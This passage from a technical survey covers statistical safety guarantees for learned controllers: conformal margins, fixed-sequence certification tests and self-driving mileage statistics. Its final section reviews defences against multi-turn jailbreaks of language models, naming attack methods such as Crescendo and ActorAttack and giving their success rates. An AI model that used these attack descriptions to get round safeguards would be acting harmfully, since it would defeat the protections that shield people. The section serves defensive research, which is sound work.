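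This condition comes from the formula for growing margins. When the margin shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ < 1. With exact quantiles, a margin that starts above r* keeps shrinking and never falls below r*, so it converges for any κ < 1. This may be why the margins settled in experiments with κ = 0.6 and κ = 0.8, values that the convergence theorem does not cover.

A valid bound on κ can be far too large to use. A change in a car's actions alters its path, which alters a pedestrian's path, and both differences can grow at every later step. Suppose a difference in either path can grow by 5 percent per step, a unit change in an action directly moves the car and the pedestrian by up to 0.1 each, and a unit change in the car's position moves the pedestrian by up to 0.1. The formula in *Safe Planning* gives β = 2.8 for 10 steps, 14 for 20 steps and 459 for 50 steps.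 To keep the bound on κ below 1 over 50 steps, a unit change in the margin could alter each action by at most about 0.002. The bound for barrier-function filters also grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the sensitivities from data, for example from the steepest change observed between different margins. Under suitable assumptions, this estimate is an upper bound at a chosen confidence level. But measuring the effect of a small margin requires running the system with that margin before anyone has shown it is safe.

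### A pedestrian and five quadcopters

The first test was a simulated car that had to reach a goal while staying at least 0.8 units from a pedestrian. The pedestrian moved away from the car, more strongly the closer it came, but the predictor assumed a straight walk at constant speed. Each episode had 1,000 runs of 50 steps, and the target was 90 percent coverage. Here coverage means the share of runs in which the pedestrian stays within the margin of the predicted path throughout. The experiment compared five rules:

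| Rule | New calibration each episode | Allowance for the change of policy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer by search | yes | found by computing the policy for many candidate margins | at or above target |
| Transfer by formula | yes | κ times the change in margin | at or above target |
| Naive | yes | none | near zero at first, then recovers |
| One-time | no | included, but with q from the first episode | falls to near zero |
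| Split | no | none, with q from runs in which the pedestrian ignores the car | near zero |

With both transfer rules, the margin shrank from its large initial value to about 0.78, which let the car take a better path. The two fixed rules used a margin of about 0.54 and had even lower costs, but they had no valid guarantee. The naive rule failed early because the first, very large margin kept the car so far away that the pedestrian hardly reacted. The measured errors were therefore small, which made the next margin small too, and the car came close enough to provoke a much stronger reaction.

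Near-zero coverage is a severe failure of the guarantee, but it does not mean that the car nearly always came too close, because a pedestrian can also leave the predicted region by moving away from the car.

In the second test, a simulated quadcopter flew among five others, and a barrier filter kept it away from their predicted positions. The first calibration gave q ≈ 1.31 metres, so with κ = 0.6 the formula reduced the margin from 8 metres to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres. After five updates the margin was about 1.02 metres, and the quadcopter's reward had risen from about 1.6 to 2.68. The fixed rules kept the margin at 1.31 metres and gave lower rewards.

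None of the four rules led to a collision in this test, including those that ignored the change of policy. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions while flying among similar vehicles, so they kept clear on their own and changed their behaviour little when the margin changed. The test is therefore good evidence that the transfer rule can remove unnecessary caution, but not that it prevents collisions.

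The margin in this test was the largest of five quantiles, one for each neighbour. If each neighbour stays within the margin in at least 90 percent of runs, all five are guaranteed to do so together in only 50 percent of runs. Measured coverage stayed above 90 percent, but guaranteeing that level for all five together would require a stricter quantile for each.

### Barrier-function filters

The June 2026 study uses the same update rule, with the largest model error during a run as the score. Besides barrier functions, it covers control Lyapunov functions, which steer a system to a target state instead of keeping it within limits. One test was to balance a pendulum, with κ = 0.8, and another was to cross the maze of round obstacles mentioned earlier, with κ = 0.3. The table gives the results after the last update:

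| Margin rule | Pendulum: coverage | Pendulum: stable runs | Maze: margin | Maze: coverage | Maze: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0% | 36% | 0 | 0% | 26% |
| Calibrated once | 98% | 100% | 2.25 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, no allowance | 99% | 100% | 2.34 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Transfer rule | 100% | 100% | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

On the pendulum, the three margins differed by only 0.2 percent, so the allowance for policy changes made no practical difference. In the maze, the transfer rule's margin was 6 percent larger than the one from a single calibration, yet coverage rose from 66.8 to 99.8 percent. Most runs must therefore have had nearly the same largest error, and the smaller margin fell just below that error in a third of all runs. Every margin in that range kept the system safe, so these tests show a clear benefit from having a margin but no additional safety benefit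 from the transfer rule, whose advantage here is that the guarantee holds.

A third test used a single quadcopter that had to fly through a corridor between wide columns. A larger margin made the model less accurate, because the vehicle kept braking and restarting in front of gaps that the filter treated as too narrow, and the model left out effects that matter in those manoeuvres. With the initial margin of 2, the quadcopter tried to fly around the obstacles. With the margin from a single calibration, 0.671, it entered the course and got stuck. The transfer rule reduced the margin further, until the vehicle could pass through safely. A one-time calibration can therefore also set too large a margin, if the errors it measures are partly caused by the margin itself.

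### Margins that adapt during operation

Adaptive conformal methods avoid the need for a bound on κ by changing the margin while the system runs. A simple version updates the margin ρ after every step:

ρ ← ρ + η·(m − α)

Here m is 1 if the residual exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a miss raises the margin by 0.095 and a covered step lowers it by 0.005. The margin stays level when there are 19 covered steps for each miss.

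Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the share of misses is exactly

α + (final margin − initial margin)/(ηT)

If the margin always stays between 0 and 1, the share of misses over 1,000 steps is between 4 and 6 percent. This does not require exchangeable data, so it holds even if the policy keeps changing.

However, it applies only to the long-run average. Five hundred misses in 10,000 steps would meet the target even if all of them happened next to a wall. The margin also grows only after a miss, which may already have caused a violation. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that adaptive methods generally do not provide a probability that a given run will be safe.

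The method can also fail if a larger margin increases the error. In the example with the wrong sign, each increase in the margin makes the filter push harder in the harmful direction, so the error continues to exceed the margin. The margin then grows without limit unless the motor reaches its maximum, and the long-run result no longer applies.

Adapting the margin can make a large difference where a larger margin helps. Kushwaha and Biron conclude that their filter stays safe when the model remains inaccurate, as it did for the simulated running robots, because the margin adapts during training. The robots still exceeded their speed limits on up to 2.4 percent of steps, which would be too often if each violation could damage a real machine.

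### Staying close to a safe policy

Instead of enlarging the margin to suit a new policy, *Conformal Policy Control*, a method published in March 2026, limits how far the policy may change. It starts from a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is known to be at most α, and an optimised policy π₁ that promises a higher reward. The loss could be 1 when an action violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The method combines the policies by limiting the ratio of their action probabilities:

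π_β(a) is proportional to min(π₁(a), β·π₀(a))

A small β gives the safe policy, and a large β gives the optimised one. The system's designers know both policies' probabilities, so they can use data from the safe policy to estimate the risk of any combination of the two. They weight each recorded action by π_β(a)/π₀(a), which is how many times as likely the combined policy is to choose it as the safe policy.

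Suppose a controller chooses between a bold action that violates a constraint in 30 percent of cases and a cautious one that does so in 2 percent. The safe policy is bold 10 percent of the time and the optimised policy 80 percent:

| Policy | Bold actions | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 10% | 4.8% |
| Combined, β = 0.5 | 20% | 7.6% |
| Combined, β = 0.8 | 29% | 10.0% |
| Combined, β = 1 | 33% | 11.3% |
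| Optimised policy | 80% | 24.4% |

With a tolerance of 10 percent, the best choice is β = 0.8. Each recorded bold action then has a weight of 2.86 and each cautious one a weight of 0.79.

Violation rates estimated from real data are uncertain. If the designers estimated the risk for every β and picked the least cautious policy that looked safe, they would tend to pick one whose risk they had underestimated. The method reduces this bias by increasing β step by step from its smallest value and stopping before the first value that fails. At each step it also includes one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, B, to represent the next, unknown outcome.

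The resulting guarantee is that the average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were replaced. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 11.8 percent. Unlike the transfer rule, this guarantee needs no bound on how the system responds to a new policy, because reweighting uses outcomes that have already been observed.

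Like the reweighting described earlier, this works only for actions that the old policy sometimes takes, and only while the environment stays the same. The guarantee covers average risk across situations, so it can hold even if some kinds of situation are much more dangerous than others. It also assumes exact weights, but these take too long to compute when a policy changes repeatedly, so the experiments used approximations.

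The method is also harder to apply to long sequences of control actions, because the weight of a whole run is the product of the probability ratios at each step. If a new policy makes every action in a 100-step run 10 percent more likely, the weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800, so a few runs would determine the estimate. The method is therefore better suited to separate decisions, and the experiments used tasks of that kind.

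In one experiment, a learning system chose which data points to measure next, and a constraint ruled out some of them. The method kept violations at the 20 percent target on three data sets while the system's predictions improved. In another experiment, a small generative model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simplified version of protein design. Without the method, the share of unusable proposals rose above 80 percent. When the method tolerated a share somewhat above 60 percent, the search found slightly better sequences than it did without the method, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. A tolerance this high makes sense when a violation only wastes a test, but not when it damages a machine.

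### When an optimiser chooses the point

A conformal bound applies to a new case from the same source as the calibration data. An optimiser instead searches for the point with the best objective value that passes a check, and errors in the model affect which points pass. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) tried to extend the guarantee to points chosen this way in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*.

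Their method fits one model ĥ(x) to predict the constrained quantity and a second model û(x) to predict the size of the first model's error. It then calculates the conformal quantile q of the ratio |y − ĥ(x)|/û(x) on separate calibration data. If the quantity must be at least 50, the optimiser may choose only points where

ĥ(x) − q·û(x) ≥ 50

The theorem states that any point the optimiser may choose is truly feasible with probability at least 1 − α. It assumes that among truly feasible points, and likewise among infeasible ones, those that pass the check are as likely as the rest to have intervals containing the true value.

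Ovalle and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable but acknowledge that it could fail. A more basic problem is that the proof also applies the assumption to infeasible points. An infeasible point passes only if its whole interval lies within the limits, but its true value lies outside them, so the interval of an infeasible point that passes never contains the true value. The assumption requires the interval to contain the true value at least 90 percent of the time when α is 0.1. Both can be true only if no infeasible point ever passes, which is a stronger condition than the theorem's conclusion.

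Without the assumption, the conformal bound still limits false acceptances. If the bound holds separately for feasible and infeasible points, as the theorem requires, at most 10 percent of infeasible points from the original source pass the check. These can still be a large share of the points that pass. Suppose 200 of 1,000 designs are feasible and 180 of them pass. Up to 80 of the 800 infeasible designs may also pass, so as many as 31 percent of the accepted designs could be infeasible. The optimiser may select exactly those designs, as in the earlier example with 100 plans.

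The method nevertheless worked well in experiments. In the first, the optimiser designed a chemical reactor at the lowest cost, subject to a minimum product flow. A simulator supplied 1,000 noisy data points for fitting and calibration, and was then used to check the true flow for each chosen design. With each of the four types of model, at least 90 percent of the designs chosen for 100 randomly generated sets of costs met the minimum. None of the four reached 90 percent without a conformal margin. Ensembles of up to 50 models came close only when they consisted of neural networks. For neural networks, the conformal designs cost about 7 percent more than those from the ensembles, but the optimiser found them about 100 times faster.

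The task in the second experiment was to design food baskets that people had to find palatable. The conformal method was again the only one to reach 90 percent. The "true" palatability came from a neural network fitted to all 5,000 baskets, so the test measured agreement with a larger model rather than with people.

These results suggest that the optimiser did not exploit the remaining errors much on these two problems. The evidence is weaker than 100 trials might imply, because all the trials in an experiment used the same fitted model and calibration data. An unlucky calibration set would have affected all of them.

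An engineer could address the mismatch directly by solving the problem for many sets of costs, testing each design the optimiser chooses, and calibrating the margin on those errors. But the new quantile would change which designs pass, and therefore which ones the optimiser chooses, so the margin would again depend on itself. The engineer can avoid this by fixing the margin first and then counting how many of the chosen designs break the limit in real tests.

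## Testing the controller on fresh episodes

An engineer can also test a whole controller by freezing the policy, the filter and its margin, running them together on the real system, and counting the episodes that break a limit. The result does not depend on how good the model is. A controller with a poor model passes if the system stays safe anyway. The test also catches failures that an excellent model would not prevent, such as those caused by motors that are too weak.

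Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested neural network controllers on fresh episodes. In one test, a simulated walking robot had to cover a set distance without falling, drifting sideways or tilting by more than 45 degrees. Its controller was too large for the exact verification tools of the time, but 160 runs or fewer, on average, were enough to decide whether the robot succeeded with a given probability.

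This kind of test evaluates one controller, but the engineer usually has to choose a margin as well. If the engineer tests several margins and keeps whichever passes, each test is another chance for an unsafe margin to pass by luck.

### A fixed order of margins

Kushwaha and Biron avoid this problem by fixing the candidate margins and their order before any testing. Each candidate is a multiple of the original margin, which they call a scale. The engineer also chooses an acceptable risk α, an error probability δ and a number of episodes n. The procedure is then:

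1. Run n new episodes at the largest scale, each from a random starting state.
2. Count the unsafe episodes, k.
3. Calculate p, the probability of seeing k or fewer unsafe episodes if the true risk were exactly α. This is the binomial sum of C(n,i)·αⁱ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to k.
4. If p is at most δ, the scale passes. Move to the next smaller scale and run n new episodes there.
5. Stop at the first scale that fails, and return the last one that passed. If the first scale fails, there is no certificate.

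With α and δ both at 5 percent and 300 episodes per scale, a scale passes if it has at most 8 unsafe episodes. Suppose the scales are tested in the order 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the first five have 0, 1, 3, 7 and 14 unsafe episodes. The procedure stops at 0.5, the first scale to fail, and returns a scale of 1. The engineer is not allowed to go on to test 0.

The probability of returning a scale whose true risk exceeds α is at most δ. The procedure can return such a scale only if it reaches the first one in the order and that scale passes. That scale is tested on new episodes, which the earlier results do not influence. A scale with a risk of exactly α passes with probability at most δ, and a riskier scale is less likely to pass. The bound therefore holds regardless of the length of the list.

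The proof requires independent episodes, but it makes no assumptions about the model and does not require larger margins to be safer. Testing each margin on the states and errors that occur when it is used also avoids the circular dependence between margin and data.

The underlying method is fixed sequence testing, which *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) used to calibrate prediction models on one shared data set. The common alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ among the candidates. With six scales, it would lower the threshold from 8 to 6 unsafe episodes in 300. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) applies such tests to safe reinforcement learning from recorded data. On one navigation task, fixed sequence testing gave a certificate in 65 percent of repetitions, compared with 30 percent for Bonferroni.

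### How many episodes a certificate needs

At 5 percent risk and 95 percent confidence, the smallest possible test is 59 episodes with no unsafe one. Longer tests allow some unsafe episodes and are much less likely to reject a good controller:

| Episodes | Unsafe episodes allowed | Chance of passing if true risk is 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% | 17% | 4.8% |
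| 100 | 1 | 74% | 40% | 19% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 4 | 95% | 63% | 28% | 2.6% |
| 300 | 8 | 99.6% | 85% | 45% | 3.4% |

A controller with a true risk of 3 percent meets the 5 percent requirement but would fail the longest of these tests more than half the time. The lack of a certificate is therefore only weak evidence that a controller is unsafe.

### Results

Kushwaha and Biron applied the procedure to 80 filtered policies, trained with two learning algorithms (SAC and PPO) on eight simulated tasks, with five training runs for each combination. With 300 episodes per scale, 68 policies received a certificate. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, so a few false ones would not have been surprising. But in 200 further episodes per policy, none of the 68 was unsafe more than 4 percent of the time.

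The 12 policies without a certificate were all PPO policies for quadrotors. Five had a risk of about 7 percent, so rejecting them was correct. The other seven had a risk of around 3 percent, and 300 episodes are often too few to distinguish that from 5 percent.

For the SAC policies, the cost of a certificate varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Certified scale | Unsafe episodes, original margin | Unsafe episodes, certified margin | Return, original margin | Return, certified margin |
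|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, path following | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 135 | 135 |
| Quadrotor 2D, path following | 0 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 212 | 212 |
| Quadrotor 3D, path following | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 214 | 214 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 1 or 2 | 28.0% | 0.1% | 2,710 | 1,878 |
| Walker, speed limit | 2 or 4 | 79.7% | 0.1% | 2,546 | 318 |

The quadrotors and the cart-pole needed no margin. Walker lost almost 90 percent of its return because the certified margin keeps it safe largely by making it move slowly.

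The violation rate depends heavily on whether steps or episodes are counted. Walker exceeded its speed limit on only 2.4 percent of steps, but those steps were spread over about 80 percent of its episodes. HalfCheetah exceeded its limit on practically zero percent of steps, but in 28 percent of episodes.

Trying several margins in sequence certified all 20 policies for the running robots, whereas a single test of the original margin on 200 episodes would have certified 6. On the cart-pole tasks, the order of the margins caused a failure. The first test used a scale of 8, at which no action could satisfy all the constraints at once, so every policy failed and the procedure ended. Kushwaha and Biron then fixed a second order of 1, 0.5 and 0 and ran new episodes, and all 20 cart-pole policies passed. Because they chose the second order after the first had failed, the error probability for the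 two stages together is up to 2δ, or 10 percent.

The test works for any policy, including one trained without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed without a filter, and 114 passed when one was added after training and its margin was chosen by the same procedure. The filter gives the engineer a setting to adjust until the policy passes, but it can greatly reduce the return. For running robots trained without any constraint, the average return fell from 7,267 to 543.

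A certificate covers only the events that count as unsafe. Here an episode counted as unsafe only if it broke a limit that had a row in the filter, so the 3D quadrotor could pass while breaking other limits on about one step in eight. Penalizing every violation during training, with a weight that rises until violations are rare, reduced those other violations to 0.0 percent of steps, but the return on the 3D path-following task fell from 213 to 204.

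### Finding the cause of a failure

A controller may fail the test because the model is inaccurate, the motors are too weak, or the filter does not look far enough ahead. More data would help only with the first problem, so it is worth finding the cause before collecting more.

One way to check whether the model caused a failure is to replace the model and repeat the test. When Kushwaha and Biron replaced the fitted model with the simulator's physical model, the quadrotor with 5 percent extra weight failed just as often, so errors in the fitted model did not cause those failures. The lighter quadrotor failed much less often, which suggests that errors in the fitted model were the main cause of its failures.

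Kushwaha and Biron attribute the heavier quadrotor's failures to its limited thrust, but another of their experiments suggests that the thrust was often sufficient if the filter kept the vehicle further from the limit. They repeated the certification with one of six conditions drawn at random for each episode, including extra weight, reduced weight and a delay. Most of the 3D quadrotor policies passed at 2 to 8 times the original margin. With these larger margins, the heavier quadrotor was unsafe in 0 to 16 percent of episodes, instead of all of them. Replacing the model could not show that the thrust was sufficient, because neither model included the extra weight.

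No margin passed for the cart-pole under the random conditions, because a one-step delay was enough to make about a third of all episodes unsafe.

The controller failed differently on the navigation task Point Run 0. In this task, a robot runs along a corridor and must not touch the sides. It can push only in the direction it is facing, so it has to turn before it can push away from a wall. With the SAC policies, 26 percent of episodes were unsafe, compared with 16 percent for a method that used a cost penalty and no filter. The model was not the cause, since its margins held well on this task, as noted earlier. None of the five policies passed at any margin up to eight times the original, because a larger margin only made the filter use more slack.

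The robot has enough force to avoid the wall, but turning does not move it away from the wall within one step. A filter that predicts only one step therefore cannot account for the turn's benefit. Kushwaha and Biron conclude that the task needs a filter that predicts further ahead, though they did not test one. On the other navigation task, all ten policies passed with no margin.

Three of the five PPO policies passed on Point Run 0. The filter used slack on far fewer steps with PPO than with SAC, so a policy can apparently learn to avoid the situations that a one-step filter cannot handle.

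### What voids a certificate

A certificate holds for one fixed controller, in one environment, with one distribution of starting states, so online adaptation of the margin has to stay off and any update to the policy requires a new test. With six scales and 300 episodes each, the new test can take 1,800 episodes. No certificate covers training, because the policy changes throughout.

Starting states are easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of their study, Kushwaha and Biron reported that their filter reduced violations on a quadrotor task by 96.8 percent. They later found that the benchmark software had silently replaced their settings, so about two thirds of the 3D episodes started outside the angle limit. The path the quadrotor had to follow also exceeded the speed limit on 41 percent of its steps. A test under those conditions is weak evidence of how the filter would perform on a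 vehicle that starts safely and has a path it can fly.

A controller certified on a mixture of conditions can also have a high risk in one of them. If one episode in six has extra weight and 16 percent of those are unsafe, they add only 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, so the controller can pass a 5 percent limit and still be a poor choice for someone who always carries extra weight.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) describes a system that starts with a large margin known to be safe and collects evidence for smaller ones while it runs, without stopping for a separate test. Each candidate margin has a score that starts at 1. In one example, with an acceptable risk of 10 percent per step, the score is multiplied by 1.05 after each step if the model's error stays within the candidate margin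 and by 0.55 if it doesn't. The candidate passes when its score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if the error never exceeds the margin.

If the true risk were 10 percent or more, the score could not rise on average, and it would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The engineer can therefore check the score after every step without weakening the guarantee.

The method needs stronger assumptions in return. The engineer has to know a margin that is always large enough and always leaves an action available. The score shows only that the risk was low at some point in the past, and switching to a smaller margin changes the system's behaviour, so the engineer also needs a bound on how much the risk can rise afterwards. The guarantee limits the risk per step, so a 10 percent limit would allow ten misses in 100 steps, on average.

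### Rare accidents and tests on real machines

A risk of 5 percent per episode is far too high for a car or an aircraft, and showing that the risk is ten times lower takes about ten times as many episodes. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, an engineer needs 2,995 safe episodes in a row. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least that safe. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million. By March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo had passed 220 million miles, with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. Even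 with no deaths, 220 million miles would only show a rate below 1.36 per 100 million. A certificate would also require all those miles to come from one unchanged controller.

Simulation makes it practical to run many episodes, and a search can find rare failures that random tests miss. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, added random errors to the position of a nearby vehicle as perceived by a commercial truck's planner. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 episodes, which supports a collision risk below about 0.15 percent per episode. They then used two methods that learn which errors are dangerous. One produced collisions in 94.6 percent of 300 episodes, mostly with very unlikely errors. The other produced nine collisions in 300 episodes, with errors about as likely as those in the random tests. The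 truck's brakes could not have prevented four of these nine collisions, and the other five were failures of the planner.

The search deliberately favours dangerous cases, so these percentages do not estimate the risk on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each case to reflect how likely it really is. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes such an estimate, with error bounds for a finite number of samples. The corrected estimate still measures risk in the simulator. If the simulator models the brakes or the road incorrectly, a controller can pass in simulation and fail on the real vehicle.

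Tests on the real machine don't rely on a model's predictions, but they can cause the damage they are meant to prevent. A controller that violates the constraint in 5 percent of episodes will have about 15 unsafe episodes in 300, and a controller can pass the test with as many as 8. An engineer can limit the harm by stopping at the ninth, since the controller has already failed. Kalra and Paddock describe another precaution, a trained driver who takes over a self-driving car when a failure seems imminent. The developers then have to predict what the car would have done without the driver.

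Real tests are usually small because they are expensive. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) notes that most robotics studies run only 20 to 40 trials. Forty trials without a failure show only that the risk is below about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The paper's method runs some trials both on the robot and in simulation, measures the average difference, and uses it to correct the results of many more simulated trials. In experiments on robot arms, this reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 percent, but it gave no reduction when the simulator differed too much from reality.

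## Predicted-state constraints for language models and software agents

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some users get around this training, for instance by moving gradually from harmless questions to a harmful one. A language model can also work as a software agent that clicks buttons, runs commands and sends messages for a user. In both cases, harm may appear several steps after the message or action that made it possible, so researchers have adapted predicted-state constraints from control engineering.

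### What state, action and constraint mean here

| System | State | Action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | a numerical summary of the conversation so far | the user's next message | the next response is not harmful |
| Hidden activations | the numbers inside the language model at one layer after the latest token | a change to those numbers | a learned classifier rates them as safe |
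| Computer environment | files, records and what is on the screen | the agent's next click, command or tool call | the result breaks no safety rule |

In a conversation, the action comes from the user, who may be the attacker. A filter can reject the user's message, but it can't replace it with the nearest safe one, which is what a filter for motor commands would do with an unsafe command.

The constraint is also harder to define than a temperature limit, because no formula measures how harmful a paragraph is. Researchers usually have people or another language model rate many examples, then train a network to predict the ratings. An unsafe step can therefore pass because the predicted state is wrong, the network mispredicts the rating for that state, or the original ratings are wrong. The earlier bound for a learned constraint covers only the first two errors.

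### A barrier function for dialogue

Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, treat a conversation as a dynamical system. An existing embedding model converts each message and response into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Two small neural networks then form the surrogate model. If u_k is the user's message in turn k,

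- predicted state: x_k = f̂(x_(k−1), u_k), starting from x_0 = 0
- predicted response: g(x_k, u_k)

Training makes the predicted response as close as possible to the embedding of the actual response, but when the filter is running, actual responses do not enter the state. After eight turns, the state is the result of eight successive predictions, with no measurements to correct them. The same messages also produce the same state regardless of which language model answers them or whether it complies.

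A third network takes the previous state and the new message and predicts how a judge would rate the next response from 1 to 5, where 5 is unsafe. The barrier score is

score = p(5) − the largest of p(1), p(2), p(3) and p(4)

Unlike h in earlier sections, this score is negative when the most likely rating is a safe one. The filter rejects a message if the score plus a threshold η is 0 or more. Suppose p(5) is 0.30 and the most likely safe rating has a probability of 0.25. The score is 0.05, so the filter rejects the message, even though the predictor gives the response a 70 percent chance of being safe.

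The barrier function is the highest score over all messages a user could plausibly send next, plus η. If it is negative, no plausible message should lead to a harmful response. In use, the filter scores only the message it has received instead of computing this maximum. The predicted next state matters mainly in training, where one part of the objective penalises high scores one turn ahead. With η = 0, removing this part raised one attack method's success rate against GPT-3.5-turbo from 13.5 to 38.5 percent.

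The training data were 5,327 conversations that four published attack methods had produced with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. About 42 percent ended in a harmful response. Hu and colleagues then tested the filter on 200 other harmful goals, with η = 0.001 in the main tests. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks without and with the filter:

| Language model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day |
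|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 58.5 → 4.0 | 56.0 → 23.5 | 78.5 → 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 → 3.5 | 56.5 → 26.0 | 72.5 → 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 → 4.0 | 35.0 → 15.0 | 32.5 → 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0 → 11.0 | 37.0 → 30.0 | 25.0 → 13.5 |

The filter helped on models that were not in its training data, though much less against some attacks than others. GPT-4o rated the responses in both training and testing, so any systematic mistake in its ratings would not show up in these results.

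Scores can range from −1 to 1, but many lie very close to the boundary. Raising η from 0 to 0.001 cut ActorAttack's success against GPT-3.5-turbo from 13.5 to 4.0 percent. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66 to 48 percent, because rejected questions counted as wrong answers. So about 18 percent of the test consisted of harmless questions that the model answered correctly but that scored within 0.001 of the boundary. The filter was trained only on conversations from attacks, so isolated exam questions were unlike its training data. Performance in ordinary conversations fell much less. Hu and colleagues recommend η = 0.0005 as a compromise.

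### What the dialogue theorem assumes

By the theorem, a conversation stays safe if, at every turn, the barrier function is negative at the current state and at every next state a plausible message could lead to. Nobody can list all plausible messages, so a corollary assumes the recorded attack messages are the worst possible ones. It is then enough to check those.

The proof also infers a safe response from a safe predicted rating, which assumes that surrogate feasibility and true feasibility are the same. The results show that this assumption fails in practice, because in every successful attack on a filtered model, the predictor passed the message and the judge rated the response as unsafe.

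### A later test with other attacks

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested the released dialogue filter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using 120 harmful goals and seven attack methods:

| Attack method | In the filter's training data | Success without defence | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | yes | 45.0% | 7.5% |
| Crescendo | yes | 74.2% | 60.0% |
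| ICON | no | 86.7% | 7.5% |
| AMA | no | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| FITD | no | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | no | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| X-Teaming | no | 90.8% | 85.8% |

The filter reduced the average attack success rate from 74.9 to 50.6 percent. It nearly stopped ICON, which was absent from its training data, but did little against Crescendo, even though it had been trained on that method. Whether an attack method was in the training data therefore did not reliably predict how well the filter worked against it, and an engineer could not have known beforehand which new attacks the filter would stop.

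Miah and colleagues tested the dialogue filter under hard conditions. They used η = 0, which is weaker than the recommended setting, and the attacker was a larger model with several attempts at each goal. They were also promoting a competing defence, which trains the language model to weigh an innocent and a hostile reading of the whole conversation before it answers. That defence reduced the average attack success rate to 14.5 percent, but its training data included five of the seven attack methods. On FITD and AMA, which were new to both defences, attacks succeeded against it in about 20 percent of cases, compared with 74 and 32 percent respectively against the dialogue filter.

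### Steering the activations directly

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a dynamics model by intervening inside the language model. Its method, BarrierSteer, reads the activations at one layer after each token. A learned barrier b is meant to be nonnegative for activations from safe responses and negative for those from unsafe ones. The labels apply to whole responses, so even activations from harmless opening words count as unsafe if the response is unsafe.

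Let v_t be the activations after token t. The method treats the difference v_t − v_(t−1) as the system's current motion. If b(v_t) is negative, it looks for the change u that solves

minimise ‖u − (v_t − v_(t−1))‖², subject to ∇b(v_t)ᵀu + α·b(v_t) ≥ 0

It then replaces v_t with v_(t−1) + u. With one barrier, the solution adds just enough of the gradient ∇b to satisfy the condition, as the 2018 safety layer did for motor commands. With several barriers, the method combines them into one using a smooth approximation of their minimum. The correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 milliseconds for the closest earlier method at its usual setting.

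BarrierSteer edits activations that the language model has already computed, so it doesn't need to predict the next state. It still relies on the learned barrier, and it doesn't predict how the edit will change the words that follow.

The strength α determines how much of a violation the method must undo. With α = 0.01, the correction does little more than undo the latest step. Suppose v is a single number and b(v) = v. If v falls from 0.2 to −0.5, the condition requires u ≥ 0.005, and the corrected value is 0.2 + 0.005 = 0.205. If v falls from −0.4 to −0.5, the corrected value is only −0.395, which is still unsafe according to b.

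The theorem says that activations inside the learned safe set stay there and that violations shrink over time. It is conditional on three things:

- The learned barriers correctly capture which text is unsafe.
- The difference between successive activations is a good local approximation of how they evolve.
- The barriers are smooth.

Even then, the theorem concerns activations at one layer. Tran and colleagues state that it gives no strict worst-case guarantee for the generated text.

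They trained the barriers on attacks from nine published methods and tested them on the same methods with new harmful goals. A tenth attack, which they used only for testing, adapts its prompts to the defended model. The table gives success rates without and with steering:

| Language model | Nine familiar methods | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
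| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

With steering, almost none of the familiar attacks worked on any of the four models, but more than half of the adaptive attacks on Gemma still did. That success rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across training runs. General knowledge and refusals of harmless requests changed little, but Qwen's score on a mathematics test fell from 25 to 13 percent, and three of the other steering methods lowered it by about as much.

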